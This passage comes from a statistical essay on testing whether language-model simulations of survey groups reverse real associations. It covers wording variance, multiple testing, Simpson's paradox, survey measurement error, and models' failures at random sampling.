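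This distinction settles much of the disagreement about the idea. Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) objects that researchers already use ordinary tests to establish direction, and that this use is legitimate. That is true if they report every test. But if a study checks 500 associations and publishes only the surprising ones, wrong signs will be much more common among the published results. Gelman does not treat the calculation as a routine method either. Lakens (2025) quotes him describing its value as mainly rhetorical, as a help in designing studies and interpreting their results.

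The difference between two survey groups of 500 people each has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, even before weighting. If the true difference is 1.6 points, the survey difference will have the wrong sign 31% of the time, and a perfect model would then appear to be wrong. Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend making such calculations with realistic effect sizes from outside the study. They also calculate the Type M (magnitude) error, which is how much a statistically significant estimate exaggerates the true effect. In this example, a survey difference must be at least 6.2 points, almost four times the true difference, to be significant.

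### What the standard errors must include

The test is only as good as its two standard errors, and both are easy to understate.

On the survey side, unequal weights widen the margin: the Pew survey's 5,119 respondents are about as informative as a simple random sample of 3,750. Many surveys also interview several people in each neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to give similar answers. If there are m people per neighbourhood and the correlation between their answers is ρ, the variance of an overall share grows by a factor of about

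1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the standard error rises by 40%. In Case A, that increase would lower the survey's z from 2.67 to 1.91, and the 95% interval would include zero. The standard error of a difference between groups often rises less, because both groups live in the same neighbourhoods and share some of the error. Survey software can calculate the correct standard error from the weights and the neighbourhood codes.

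On the model's side, more runs reduce chance error but do nothing about the effect of the prompt's wording, which can be larger.

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two prompts that almost any reader would treat as the same. One had "RA" and the other "R.A.", and in one of the paper's two descriptions, the second also had "a great man" instead of "great". Each prompt received 168,700 answers. The share of "yes" was 87.0% for one and 94.8% for the other, with a p-value of practically zero. This real difference reflects the wording of the prompts rather than anything about Fisher.

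Each answer to a prompt is a new random draw, but all of them share whatever shift that particular wording causes. Suppose a researcher uses m wordings and n answers per group for each. The variance of the model's average difference is then

τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the difference across wordings, and σ²/n is the variance from the limited number of answers to one wording. Raising n shrinks only σ²/n. The table assumes that τ is 5 points and that the groups' shares are near 50%.

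| Wordings | Answers per group, each wording | Total per group | Standard error from answers alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

With one wording and 10,000 answers per group, a difference of −6 appears to have a z of −8.5, but its z is only −1.2 once variation between wordings is included. The researcher can't discover this from the data, because a single wording provides no information about that variation (τ). Using twenty wordings gives a far more precise estimate, even with a fifth as many answers in total.

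The bootstrap is a simple way to include variation from wording in the standard error. The researcher calculates the difference between the groups for each of, say, 20 wordings, then draws 20 of these differences at random with replacement and averages them. The researcher repeats the draw and the average several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval. The researcher should use every wording for both groups, so that any shift common to both cancels out.

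Acharyya and colleagues use a stricter test. They define a set of wordings that the user considers equivalent, estimate the share of "yes" answers for a sample of them, and treat a new prompt as different only if its share is far from all of theirs. In their experiment, adding dots to "RA" rarely counted as a real change, while replacing "statistician" with "eugenicist" did. The full experiment took about 24 million answers, which cost only about $200 with a small model. The guarantee on the error rate assumes that the shares are spread evenly between their lowest and highest values, but the shares they measured were not.

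A researcher can test for a reversal more strictly by requiring the model's difference to have the wrong sign for every wording in the set, not just on average. The average is enough to support a claim about the model's general tendency. The stricter test also supports a claim that ordinary rephrasing won't restore the right direction.

There is no population of model versions to sample from, so no standard error covers a change like OpenAI's 2023 update to GPT-3.5. A result therefore applies to one dated version. To claim that a whole family of models reverses an association, a researcher can test each version and again take the largest p-value.

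### Nineteen ways to name a party

*Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models* (Karanikolopoulos, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Ioannina, directly measured how wording affects signs. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo 2 32B, on the 2024 US presidential election. The prompts described a voter from each state and the District of Columbia, or from one of 19 demographic groups. The thesis compared the results with the official state results and CNN's exit polls.

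Every prompt ended with the words "I will vote for". Karanikolopoulos compared the probabilities of 19 pairs of endings, with one ending in each pair for each side, such as "the Democratic candidate" and "the Republican candidate", or "Biden" and "Trump". (The models' training data ended before Joe Biden withdrew.) Averaging these comparisons gave each kind of voter a score, and the sign of that score was the prediction.

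The thesis then drew 19 pairs at random with replacement, 5,000 times, and recalculated the share of correct signs each time. A typical draw contains about 12 different pairs. For the base version of Llama 3.3 70B, the share ranged from 41% to 93%, depending only on which endings were in the draw. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B had the narrowest range, 67% to 83%. These ranges run from the lowest to the highest of the 5,000 results, so they are wider than 95% intervals. They still show that an unlucky choice of endings could make a model look worse than predicting a Republican win everywhere, which would have been right 59% of the time.

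The order of the voters hardly changed. For Llama's base version, the rank correlation between the scores and the real margins was 0.89, with an interval of 0.87 to 0.89. A correlation of that size usually means about 85% of pairs are in the right order.

The signs were unstable because they depended on the scores' absolute levels. Karanikolopoulos treats each score, on a log-odds scale, as the sum of four parts: the model's overall lean, the effect of the voter's description, the effect of the wording, and a remainder. All five instruction-tuned models leaned Democratic overall, which moved many Republican states across zero without changing their order. Subtracting the model's answer to a prompt with no voter description removed most of this lean. For the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B, the share of correct signs rose from 64% to 90%, while the rank correlation stayed at 0.89.

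This supports defining a reversal by the difference between groups. The overall lean and the wording effect are the same for both groups, so they cancel. Correcting a level requires assuming where zero should be. Here, subtracting the answer given without a description worked partly because the national vote was nearly even.

OLMo's remaining errors also show the value of testing both signs. After the correction, it still had the wrong sign for Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Nevada and New Hampshire. All five results were close, and the model's interval included zero each time. The two-part test therefore finds no reversals, whereas simply counting wrong signs would give five.

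Even this study probably understates the effect of wording. Twelve of the 19 pairs are six phrases in two versions that differ only in capitalization, so there are just 13 distinct phrases. The bootstrap treats all 19 as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole families of similar phrases would be safer. The study also never varied the question or the words "I will vote for".

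### Testing many associations

A comparison of a model with a survey can cover hundreds of associations. If 200 of them are absent in the population but strong in the model, testing each at the 5% level will produce about 10 false reversals.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 associations, each would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less, so Case A, at 0.0038, would fail. This limits the chance of even one false reversal to 5%, which suits a report that singles out a particular association.

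The Benjamini–Hochberg method is usually better for estimating how common reversals are. It limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank k with a threshold of 0.05 × k/20, and accepts every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0038, 0.0095 and 0.0200, and their thresholds are 0.0025, 0.0050, 0.0075, 0.0100 and 0.0125. The first four count as reversals, including Case A, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first two. With either method, the researcher corrects the larger of the two p-values for each association.

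Gelman, Hill and Yajima instead recommend fitting a multilevel model, which estimates all the differences together and moves them towards each other, especially the imprecise ones. If the true survey differences in a study average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 points, Case B's estimate would fall from +1 to +0.8, with a 72% probability that the true difference is positive. Case A's estimate would fall from +4 to +3.2, with a 99% probability. These figures are easier to interpret than p-values, but they depend on the assumed spread of the true differences, which is hard to estimate from a small set of questions.

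### Showing that an association is absent

The survey in Case B does not show a positive difference, but it doesn't show that there is no difference either. A non-significant result can mean that the survey is too small. Similarly, a model may seem to miss an association only because the study used too few wordings to detect it.

To show that a difference is absent, a researcher must first choose a margin below which a difference is too small to matter. If the margin is 3 points, the researcher must show that the true difference is both below +3 and above −3. This requires another pair of one-sided tests that must both reject, which is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic medicine is absorbed like the original. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives the same proof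 of the error rate as Berger.

In Case B, the survey's 90% interval runs from −1.5 to +3.5, so Case B fails this test too. If the estimate stayed at +1, about 52% more respondents would be enough to show that any difference is under 3 points, but showing that the difference is positive would take about six times the original number.

Some studies are too imprecise to show absence. With a standard error of 2.0, like the model's in both cases, the 90% interval is 6.6 points wide, so it cannot fit between −3 and +3 even if the estimate is exactly zero.

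### A protocol

1. Before collecting answers, write down the outcome, the two groups, the population and year, the exact model version, and the smallest difference that matters. Make sure that both differences hold the same other characteristics constant.
2. Calculate the survey difference and its standard error with the survey's weights and clusters. If the sign is unclear, the survey can't support a claim of reversal, whatever the model's answers are.
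3. Write at least 20 wordings that a reader would consider equivalent. Vary the question, the description of the group, and the names and order of the options. Don't drop any wording after seeing its results.
4. Put every wording to the model for both groups, and calculate the difference between the groups for each one.
5. Average the differences and resample the wordings to get a standard error, keeping close variants together.
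6. Test the survey's sign and the model's sign separately, and take the larger one-sided p-value.
7. Correct these p-values for the number of associations tested, including those that turned out to be uninteresting.
8. Call an association reversed only if it passes. Call it missing if the survey's sign is clear and the model's difference is within the margin, and spurious if the survey's difference is within the margin and the model's is clearly outside it. Report how many associations remain undetermined.
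9. Repeat the test when the model changes, and report each version separately.

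## When does a reversal come from the comparison itself?

A significance test can show that two differences have opposite signs, but not that they measure the same thing. If a survey table compares all graduates with all non-graduates, while the model's figures compare graduates and non-graduates of the same age, the two differences can have opposite signs and both be correct.

### Simpson's paradox

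Suppose that 80% of graduates in some population are old, but only 20% of non-graduates are. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group with a medical condition.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 55% | 60% | −5 |
| Young | 15% | 20% | −5 |
| All ages | 47% | 28% | +19 |

The share of all graduates with the condition is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 15, or 47%. For non-graduates it is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20, or 28%. The condition is less common among graduates at either age but more common among them overall, because most graduates are old and the condition is 40 points more common among the old. The 60-point gap in the share who are old adds 0.6 × 40, or 24 points, to the difference between the groups. Subtracting the 5 points by which graduates are lower at each age leaves the overall difference of 19 points.

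Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) presents Blyth's 1972 explanation that each overall share is a weighted average, and the direction can change only because the two groups have different weights. If half of each group were old, the overall shares would be 35% and 40%, and graduates would again have the lower share.

If a model is asked about two people aged 70, one a graduate and one not, the correct answer is therefore that the graduate is less likely to have the condition. A researcher who compares this answer with the survey's figures for all ages will find a reversal, and collecting more data will only make the reversal look more certain. With 1,000 people in each group, the survey difference of +19 is about nine standard errors above zero.

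The right difference to use depends on the question. A health service estimating how many graduates will need treatment should use the 47%, while someone asking whether graduates are healthier than other people their age should use the −5.

Holding more characteristics constant isn't always better. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die in infancy than other babies. Among babies with a low birth weight, however, those of smokers are less likely to die. A model that is given a low birth weight should therefore predict a lower risk of death if the mother smokes, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that smoking protects babies.

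### Each fact in a persona changes the question

"A graduate" refers to all graduates, while "a 70-year-old graduate who votes Republican" refers to a small group of them. Adding a fact to a persona therefore changes what the answers estimate, even if the researcher is still interested only in education.

The estimate also depends on how the researcher varies the personas. If the researcher pools answers over the profiles of real graduates and non-graduates, the result estimates the overall difference, which is +19 in the example. If the researcher takes one profile and changes only the education, as the Lithuanian workplace study did with its employees' characteristics, the result estimates the difference with everything else in the profile held constant. The matching survey figure is then one adjusted for those other characteristics.

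Argyle and colleagues compared their method to Simpson's paradox. They noted that the voting patterns GPT-3 produces for specific groups can differ drastically from those it produces when the prompt describes nobody in particular.

Giving a model more facts about people doesn't necessarily make its figures more accurate for every group. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave Llama 3 8B either a politician's name alone or a full set of attributes. With the attributes, the simulated votes were more accurate for parties at the political extremes. But the simulated centre-left politicians, who already supported too many proposals, supported even more.

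Another problem arises when a model writes the personas. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with 1,000 profiles per US state, drawn from census data on age, sex and race. They then had models add details in stages, from income and occupation to political views and finally a free-form description. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the details and cast the votes, the census profiles alone came closest to the real 2024 result. Each increase in model-written content moved the simulated vote to the left, until every state voted Democratic.

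The personas still had the right ages, sexes and races for each state, but the model had chosen everything else about them. Some of the error may therefore come from the mix of people it described rather than from the votes it gave to each kind of person. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that these two kinds of error can cancel out in the overall average and still distort the differences between groups.

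### What the model fills in

A model can infer facts that the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with shopping decisions. They gave GPT-4o mini the current price of a grocery product and asked what the customer had paid last time. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher past price and higher prices for competing products.

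These are sensible guesses about an ordinary shop, but they spoil an experiment in which only the current price should change. Gui and Toubia tested 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the normal price, and compared the model with about 1,000 Americans who saw randomly chosen prices. Among people, the share willing to buy fell as the price rose. In the model's answers, the share first rose with price, reversing the human pattern over part of the range, and then fell. This happened even when the price of zero was excluded.

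One explanation is that the same prompt can represent two questions. A researcher may want to know what customers would do if someone set the price at $5, but the model may answer as if the price happened to be $5, which is evidence about the shop and its other prices. If the two questions have different right answers, no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

Adding the missing facts to the prompt helped only up to a point. Describing the customer's demographics improved the results, but adding too many psychological traits made them worse. When the prompt for Coca-Cola gave a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought the drink only if it cost no more than the competitor's, although real shoppers don't all focus so closely on one number.

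Gui and Toubia got better results when they told the model that the price was random and that the customer did not know this. The error fell for every GPT model they tested, up to GPT-4.1. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. That is still very large, so ambiguity explains only part of the problem. The new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's answer as an expert instead of playing the customer, which may account for some of the improvement.

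The same reversal can happen when age is unstated. Suppose a model has the right figures for all four groups in the table but assumes that 20% of graduates and 80% of non-graduates are old, when the true shares are the other way round. It would give 23% for graduates in general and 52% for non-graduates, a difference of −29 points instead of +19. The error would be in the ages of the two groups, not in the rates of the condition at each age, and asking the model for those ages would reveal it.

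### The bias amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that a better comparison removed most of an apparent distortion. They studied Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, and the captioned web images its developers trained it on. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and used another program to classify the people as male or female.

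They measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. In their example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated ones. The amplification is then 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points.

However, more than half of the captions stated the person's gender, which the prompts never did. Captions were more likely to state a gender that was unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the images whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the rest. The engineer prompt stated no gender, and the model's 10% exactly matched the share of women in images whose captions stated none either.

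Seshadri and colleagues then made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways. These are the results for version 1.4 of the program, averaged over occupations and prompts.

| Comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
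| Captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions reused as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 |

The 0.68 figure understates the model's amplification, because a caption that mentions a woman almost always produces a picture of one. The 2.05 figure is fairer, and it is still 84% lower than the original amplification. With the ordinary prompts, about a third of the amplification remained after the closest matching, and this remaining amplification was statistically distinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts. Most, but not all, of the apparent amplification therefore came from the comparison.

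Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations in which the training and generated images leaned opposite ways, so their study concerns the size of a bias rather than its direction. They also compared the model with its training images, not with real engineers. But as they note, the mechanism resembles Simpson's paradox, because the overall figure for the training images combined images with two kinds of caption, and the prompts corresponded to only one of them.

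### Different years, answers and people

A prompt can also leave the population unclear. The marijuana question that Plečko and colleagues use as their example doesn't specify a country or year, although the reference figures describe the United States in 2023.

Opinions can change a great deal between surveys. In France, 46.5% of people agreed in 2010 that "we worry too much about the future of the environment" and too little about prices and jobs, but only 17.4% did in 2020. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on predicting national survey results for two different years. When opinion had shifted noticeably, both predictions were closer to the survey from the same one of the two years in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these shifts were small enough for an ordinary error to hide, but the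 pattern also held for most of the large ones.

Naming the year therefore makes the question precise but doesn't ensure that the model's figures reflect that year. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found the closest match with the most recent survey wave. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compared a 2019 survey with models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, leaves open whether such models reflect one period or a blend of several. A mismatch in dates is most likely to reverse a difference between groups when the gap is small and opinion is changing quickly, because one group can then overtake the other within a few years.

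How researchers code the answers can also reverse a difference between groups. Suppose 40% of men agree with a statement, 40% disagree and 20% don't know, while 35% of women agree, 25% disagree and 40% don't know. Men agree more often, but if the researcher drops the "don't know" answers, as Saha and colleagues did with their surveys, agreement is 50% among men and 58% among women. A model that can choose only "agree" or "disagree" should be compared with the second pair of figures.

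Surveys of workers or patients raise a similar difficulty, because the outcome may affect who belongs to the group. In another invented example, 30% of non-graduates and 20% of graduates have back pain. Among people without back pain, 90% of both groups have a job. Among people with back pain, 90% of graduates have a job, but only 40% of non-graduates, whose jobs are more physical. Back pain therefore affects 16% of non-graduates who work and 20% of graduates who work. A model that correctly describes all adults would appear to reverse the association when compared with a survey of employees. The sources that Plečko and colleagues use also cover different people. For example, one counts workers by occupation, and another counts arrests rather than crimes.

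### When the same people give opposite results

A reversal can occur within one survey, with no model involved. *The accuracy of self-report versus objective assessment for estimating socioeconomic inequalities* (Mulyanto, Kringos and Kunst, 2019) used data on 31,247 people from a 2014 Indonesian survey. The survey asked people whether a health worker had told them they had high blood pressure, and also measured their blood pressure.

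Their index compares the least educated people with the most educated, and a value above 1 means more disease among the least educated. It was 1.29 for measured blood pressure (95% interval 1.16 to 1.44) and 0.86 for reported diagnoses (0.74 to 0.99), so the two intervals lie on opposite sides of 1.

The reversal occurred because few people with high blood pressure knew they had it, and the least educated were the least likely to know. In the lowest education group, 24% of those with the condition reported a diagnosis, compared with 29% in the highest. The measured rates were close, at 23.2% and 21.3%, so this small difference in awareness was enough to reverse their order. The study left out people on medication, many of whom know their diagnosis, so awareness in the whole population was probably higher.

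Other countries show similar patterns. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Non-Communicable Diseases Prevalence in India* found high blood pressure in 9.4% of adults by self-report and 19.1% by measurement. The richest fifth reported more disease than the poorest, but the standardised measures showed either no strong association with wealth or more disease among poorer people. *Are estimates of socioeconomic inequalities in chronic disease artefactually narrowed* found that associations with wealth and education weakened or reversed in China, Ghana and India when researchers used symptoms or measurements instead of reported diagnoses. This did not happen consistently in Mexico, Russia and South Africa.

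A model's answers about who "has high blood pressure" could therefore match the measurements and contradict the interviews. The interviews would be misleading about blood pressure even though they recorded diagnoses accurately.

### When the survey is less accurate

People may also misreport what they do, because they forget or want to make a good impression. *Understanding and Increasing Influenza Vaccination Acceptance* notes that people's own reports overstate how many have had a flu vaccine. If everyone misreports at the same rate, this usually affects the size of a difference but not its direction:

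reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome who report having it, and specificity is the share of people without it who report not having it. If both rates are the same in each group and add up to more than 1, misreporting doesn't change the sign of the difference between groups. The sign can change when the rates differ between groups, as they did in Indonesia.

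Non-response follows a similar rule. *Bias of Vaccination Coverage in a Household Questionnaire Survey in Japan* compared a survey with official records and found that non-respondents were less likely to be vaccinated. With 85% responding, the survey overstated vaccination by less than 3%. The US survey in *Vaccination Coverage by Age 24 Months Among Children*, with household response rates of 22% to 27%, has instead understated coverage by up to 9 points for some vaccines, partly because of missing medical records.

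A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey's error is large. According to *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023*, fewer than 10% of people responded to the US Household Pulse Survey, yet the Census Bureau found that weighting removed most of the bias. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* explains that a huge sample doesn't guarantee a small error in online surveys, which miss people without internet access.

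Non-response can reverse a difference between groups. Suppose that 60% of group A and 55% of group B are vaccinated. In group A, 30% of both vaccinated and unvaccinated people respond to a survey. In group B, 30% of vaccinated people respond, but only 20% of unvaccinated people do. The survey will show vaccination rates of 60% for group A and about 65% for group B, so a model that gave the true figures would seem to have the direction wrong.

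A researcher can calculate how uneven the response would have to be. Non-response multiplies a group's odds of the outcome by the ratio of the response rate among people with the outcome to the rate among people without it. This ratio is 1.5 in group B and 1 in group A. To create a false direction, one group's ratio must exceed the other's by a factor greater than the odds ratio in the survey. That odds ratio is about 1.2 for 65% against 60%. It is 2.3 for the 47% and 28% in the first example, so non-response is a much less likely explanation there.

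A disagreement with a model can't show which side is wrong, especially since models may give socially desirable answers too. Finding out requires a third source, such as medical records or physical measurements.

### What to hold equal

Hou and Wang recommend that a human benchmark state its population, weighting and precision, and that the comparison use the same questionnaire. Before attributing a reversal to the model, a researcher should check that:

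- Both differences describe the same kind of people in the same country and year. If the survey covers only employees, the prompt has to say so.
- Both hold the same characteristics constant. It is usually easier to recalculate the survey difference to match the prompt than to do the opposite.
- The characteristics left unstated have the same mix on both sides. The researcher can take the mix from the survey, or ask the model what it assumes.
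- The outcome has the same wording, answer options and treatment of "don't know", and the same way of measuring it.
- No plausible difference in non-response or misreporting between the groups could change the survey's sign.

When several versions of the survey difference are defensible, the researcher should calculate them all. If some are positive and others negative, whether there is a reversal depends on which one is used, and the prompt has to specify which one the model should match. If they all have the same sign and the model's difference has the opposite sign under matching conditions, the error is probably the model's.

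## Does what a model samples show what it encodes?

A model may make an error because it encodes a wrong figure for a group, or because it encodes a good figure but produces answers at a rate that doesn't match it. A researcher who only counts answers can't tell these two cases apart.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) built a set of test questions called OpinionQA from Pew's surveys and took the next-token probabilities of the answer letters as the model's opinions. Many later studies copied this method, and it was the usual one for several years. These probabilities describe the model's behaviour, because they determine how it answers the questions, but researchers often treated them as a measure of what it had learned about people.

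### Describing a group and imitating it

In 2024, Meister and colleagues measured how far apart the two can be. They used questions from OpinionQA, international surveys, and a new survey on how likely people were to read each of 235 books. They asked five models to give, in several forms, the answers of groups such as Democrats. The table shows the average total variation distance (TV) from the real answers. A dash means there is no figure for that model.

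| Model | Stated distribution | String of 30 answers | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Every model did best when it stated the distribution. An even split between the options would have scored 0.363. The next-token probabilities did worse than that, partly because nearly all the probability was on one or two answers.

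When the models wrote out 30 individual answers instead of stating the shares, the error was 9% higher for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% higher for Opus. By a rough calculation, chance error in such a small sample could explain about half of GPT-4's increase but not much more than a quarter of Opus's.

The stated figures were good only by comparison, and they were too inaccurate to replace a survey. On the two datasets where Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the groups' answers, GPT-4 had an average error of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for the human guesses.

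### The same answer every time

In July 2026, Jang and colleagues found a much larger gap. They told GPT-4o that outcome A had a probability of 70% and outcome B 30%, then asked it to draw one. In 200 separate calls at a temperature of 1, it answered A every time. When they swapped the two figures, it answered B every time, so the stated probabilities affected only which single answer it gave.

A higher temperature doesn't solve this. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o gave A about 2.5 million times the probability of B. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI's interface allows, A would still be about 1,600 times as likely. Producing the intended split would require a temperature of about 17.

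Better prompts didn't solve it either. Across five tasks of this kind, the researchers tried eight ways of asking for one draw at a time, and the average TV was never below 0.43. They told the model about its bias, for example, and showed it 20 correctly distributed draws. One prompt set out a standard procedure, which for the 70/30 task means picking a random number between 0 and 1 and answering A if it is below 0.7. GPT-4o followed the procedure correctly, but all its "random" numbers for this task were between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A.

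When they asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution instead, the average TV fell to 0.03. This worked whether it gave percentages or listed 20 draws in one reply. GPT-4o seems to have composed each list as a whole rather than sampling each item separately, because repeated lists came out in almost the same order. When the researchers asked for a list with only one item, GPT-4o did as badly as before. The strings of 30 answers in the earlier study are therefore closer to descriptions than to 30 separate interviews, and they probably understate how badly those models would have done if asked for one answer per call.

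These tasks test only the ability to sample. The target is in the prompt, so the model can describe it by copying it. A TV of 0.03 is therefore no evidence that GPT-4o has learned anything about a population.

The researchers' 100 opinion questions do test such knowledge, because the model has to supply the figures itself. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, its pooled answers had an average TV of 0.46 from Pew's results. When it described the public's answers in a single reply, the TV was 0.22. The choice of personas doesn't explain the difference, because personas based on the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were least accurate, they were closer to Pew's results than its pooled answers were, with a TV of 0.34 against 0.49.

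Those descriptions covered the whole public, so they concern marginal distributions. There is less evidence on group differences. For 25 questions, the researchers compared the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans with the real gap. The simulated gap had the right direction on 16 questions, and guessing would get at least that many right about 11% of the time. When the researchers varied the wording and the order of the options between calls, the simulated gap had the right direction on 19. The model and personas stayed the same, so at least some of the wrong directions came from how the questions were asked.

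### Can models draw at random at all?

Sampling failures also occur outside opinion questions and in models other than GPT-4o. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions. When each draw came from a separate call, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. With 1,000 draws, the test is strict enough to reject a 70/30 sampler that is off by four points. But on a 70/30 target, seven of the 11 models missed by about 30 points, as a model would if it always gave the more likely answer.

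In another of their tests, the prompt gave US census shares for gender and ethnicity and asked for a description of one person. The researchers repeated it 1,000 times. Men made up 75% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 3% of Llama 4 Scout's, against a target of 49.5%. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the target was 20%, and 34% of the people it described were Asian, against a target of 6.5%. An auditor who saw only the descriptions might conclude that the two models had learned opposite things about who lives in the United States, even though the prompt gave both models the correct figures.

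*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in Google's Gemini models. In one test, the model had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one server 70% of the time and almost never chose two of the others.

The results were much better when the prompt included a random number. The larger Qwen3 models could then work out which answer the number corresponded to, and their answers passed the tests. This suggests that anyone who needs simulated individuals could have the model state the distribution once and use an ordinary program to draw from it. The simulated answers will then be only as accurate as the stated distribution.

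Some recent models sample simple distributions better. When Jang and colleagues repeated their 70/30 test, GPT-5.4 gave the more likely answer in 77% of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it in all of them. But GPT-5.4 still had a total variation distance of 0.30 to 0.50 on tasks with five possible outcomes, so passing one two-outcome test doesn't show that a model can sample accurately in general.

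### The effect of instruction tuning

Much of the problem appears after a model has learned to predict text. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Jang and colleagues tested each of the 7-billion-parameter copies on five sampling tasks.

| OLMo 2 after | Average TV from the target |
|---|---|
| Predicting text (base model) | 0.236 |
| Training on example responses | 0.321 |
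| Training on preferences between responses | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

More training doesn't always have this effect. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B had a TV of 0.203. A version with much more training on computer code and other text, but no instruction tuning, scored slightly better, at 0.168. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

Comparisons of base and tuned models are weakened by a difference in prompts, since a base model has to see a few worked examples before it answers in the right form. The researchers therefore also kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, moving them in steps from the base version to the tuned one. The error rose along the way in both model families they tried, and it rose further when they exaggerated the tuning by moving the weights past the released version.

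Next-token probabilities show the same change directly. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the base version of Qwen3 8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, while the tuned version gave one digit 66% and another 31%.

Jang and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that when training rewards single answers, the best strategy is to repeat the answer that earns the highest reward, even when the question calls for variety. They haven't established which part of the training harms sampling most, since each stage in the table builds on the one before. Base models aren't reliable samplers either, as all three in the main comparison failed both of the uneven tasks with five outcomes.

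### When lost variety changes the direction

A researcher who wants only the sign of an association may be able to ignore all this safely, depending partly on the number of possible answers.

On a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives a group's most probable answer can exaggerate or erase a difference between two groups, but it can't reverse which group has the higher share of yes answers. With three or more possible answers, it can reverse the order, as in this invented example.

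| Group | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Answer given every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 36% | 34% | 30% | Agree |
| Older | 45% | 50% | 5% | Neither |

Older people are 9 points more likely to agree in the encoded probabilities, but 100 points less likely to agree in the answers. A low temperature has a milder version of the same effect, so when a question has several options, a sign reversal in the counted answers may be absent from the underlying probabilities.

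Stated distributions and next-token probabilities can also differ on which answer is most common. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two for 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and OLMo 3.1 32B. The top answer differed for 37% of questions.

Stated distributions were closer to the survey overall, but this doesn't show that they were right in those cases, because the two methods were about equally good at identifying a country's real top answer. The stated distributions were closer because their spread was more realistic. On a scale from 0 for a unanimous answer to 1 for an even split, people's answers averaged 0.77, the stated distributions 0.83 to 0.87, and the next-token probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51. Spread probably also explains some of the improvement from 0.46 to 0.22 in the GPT-4o study, because a description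 that spread its percentages sensibly would score better than a unanimous answer even if its top answer was wrong.

A flat distribution can also score well by coincidence. With no country in the prompt, OLMo's stated answers were closer to Mongolia's than to those of all but one other country. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, while Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly.

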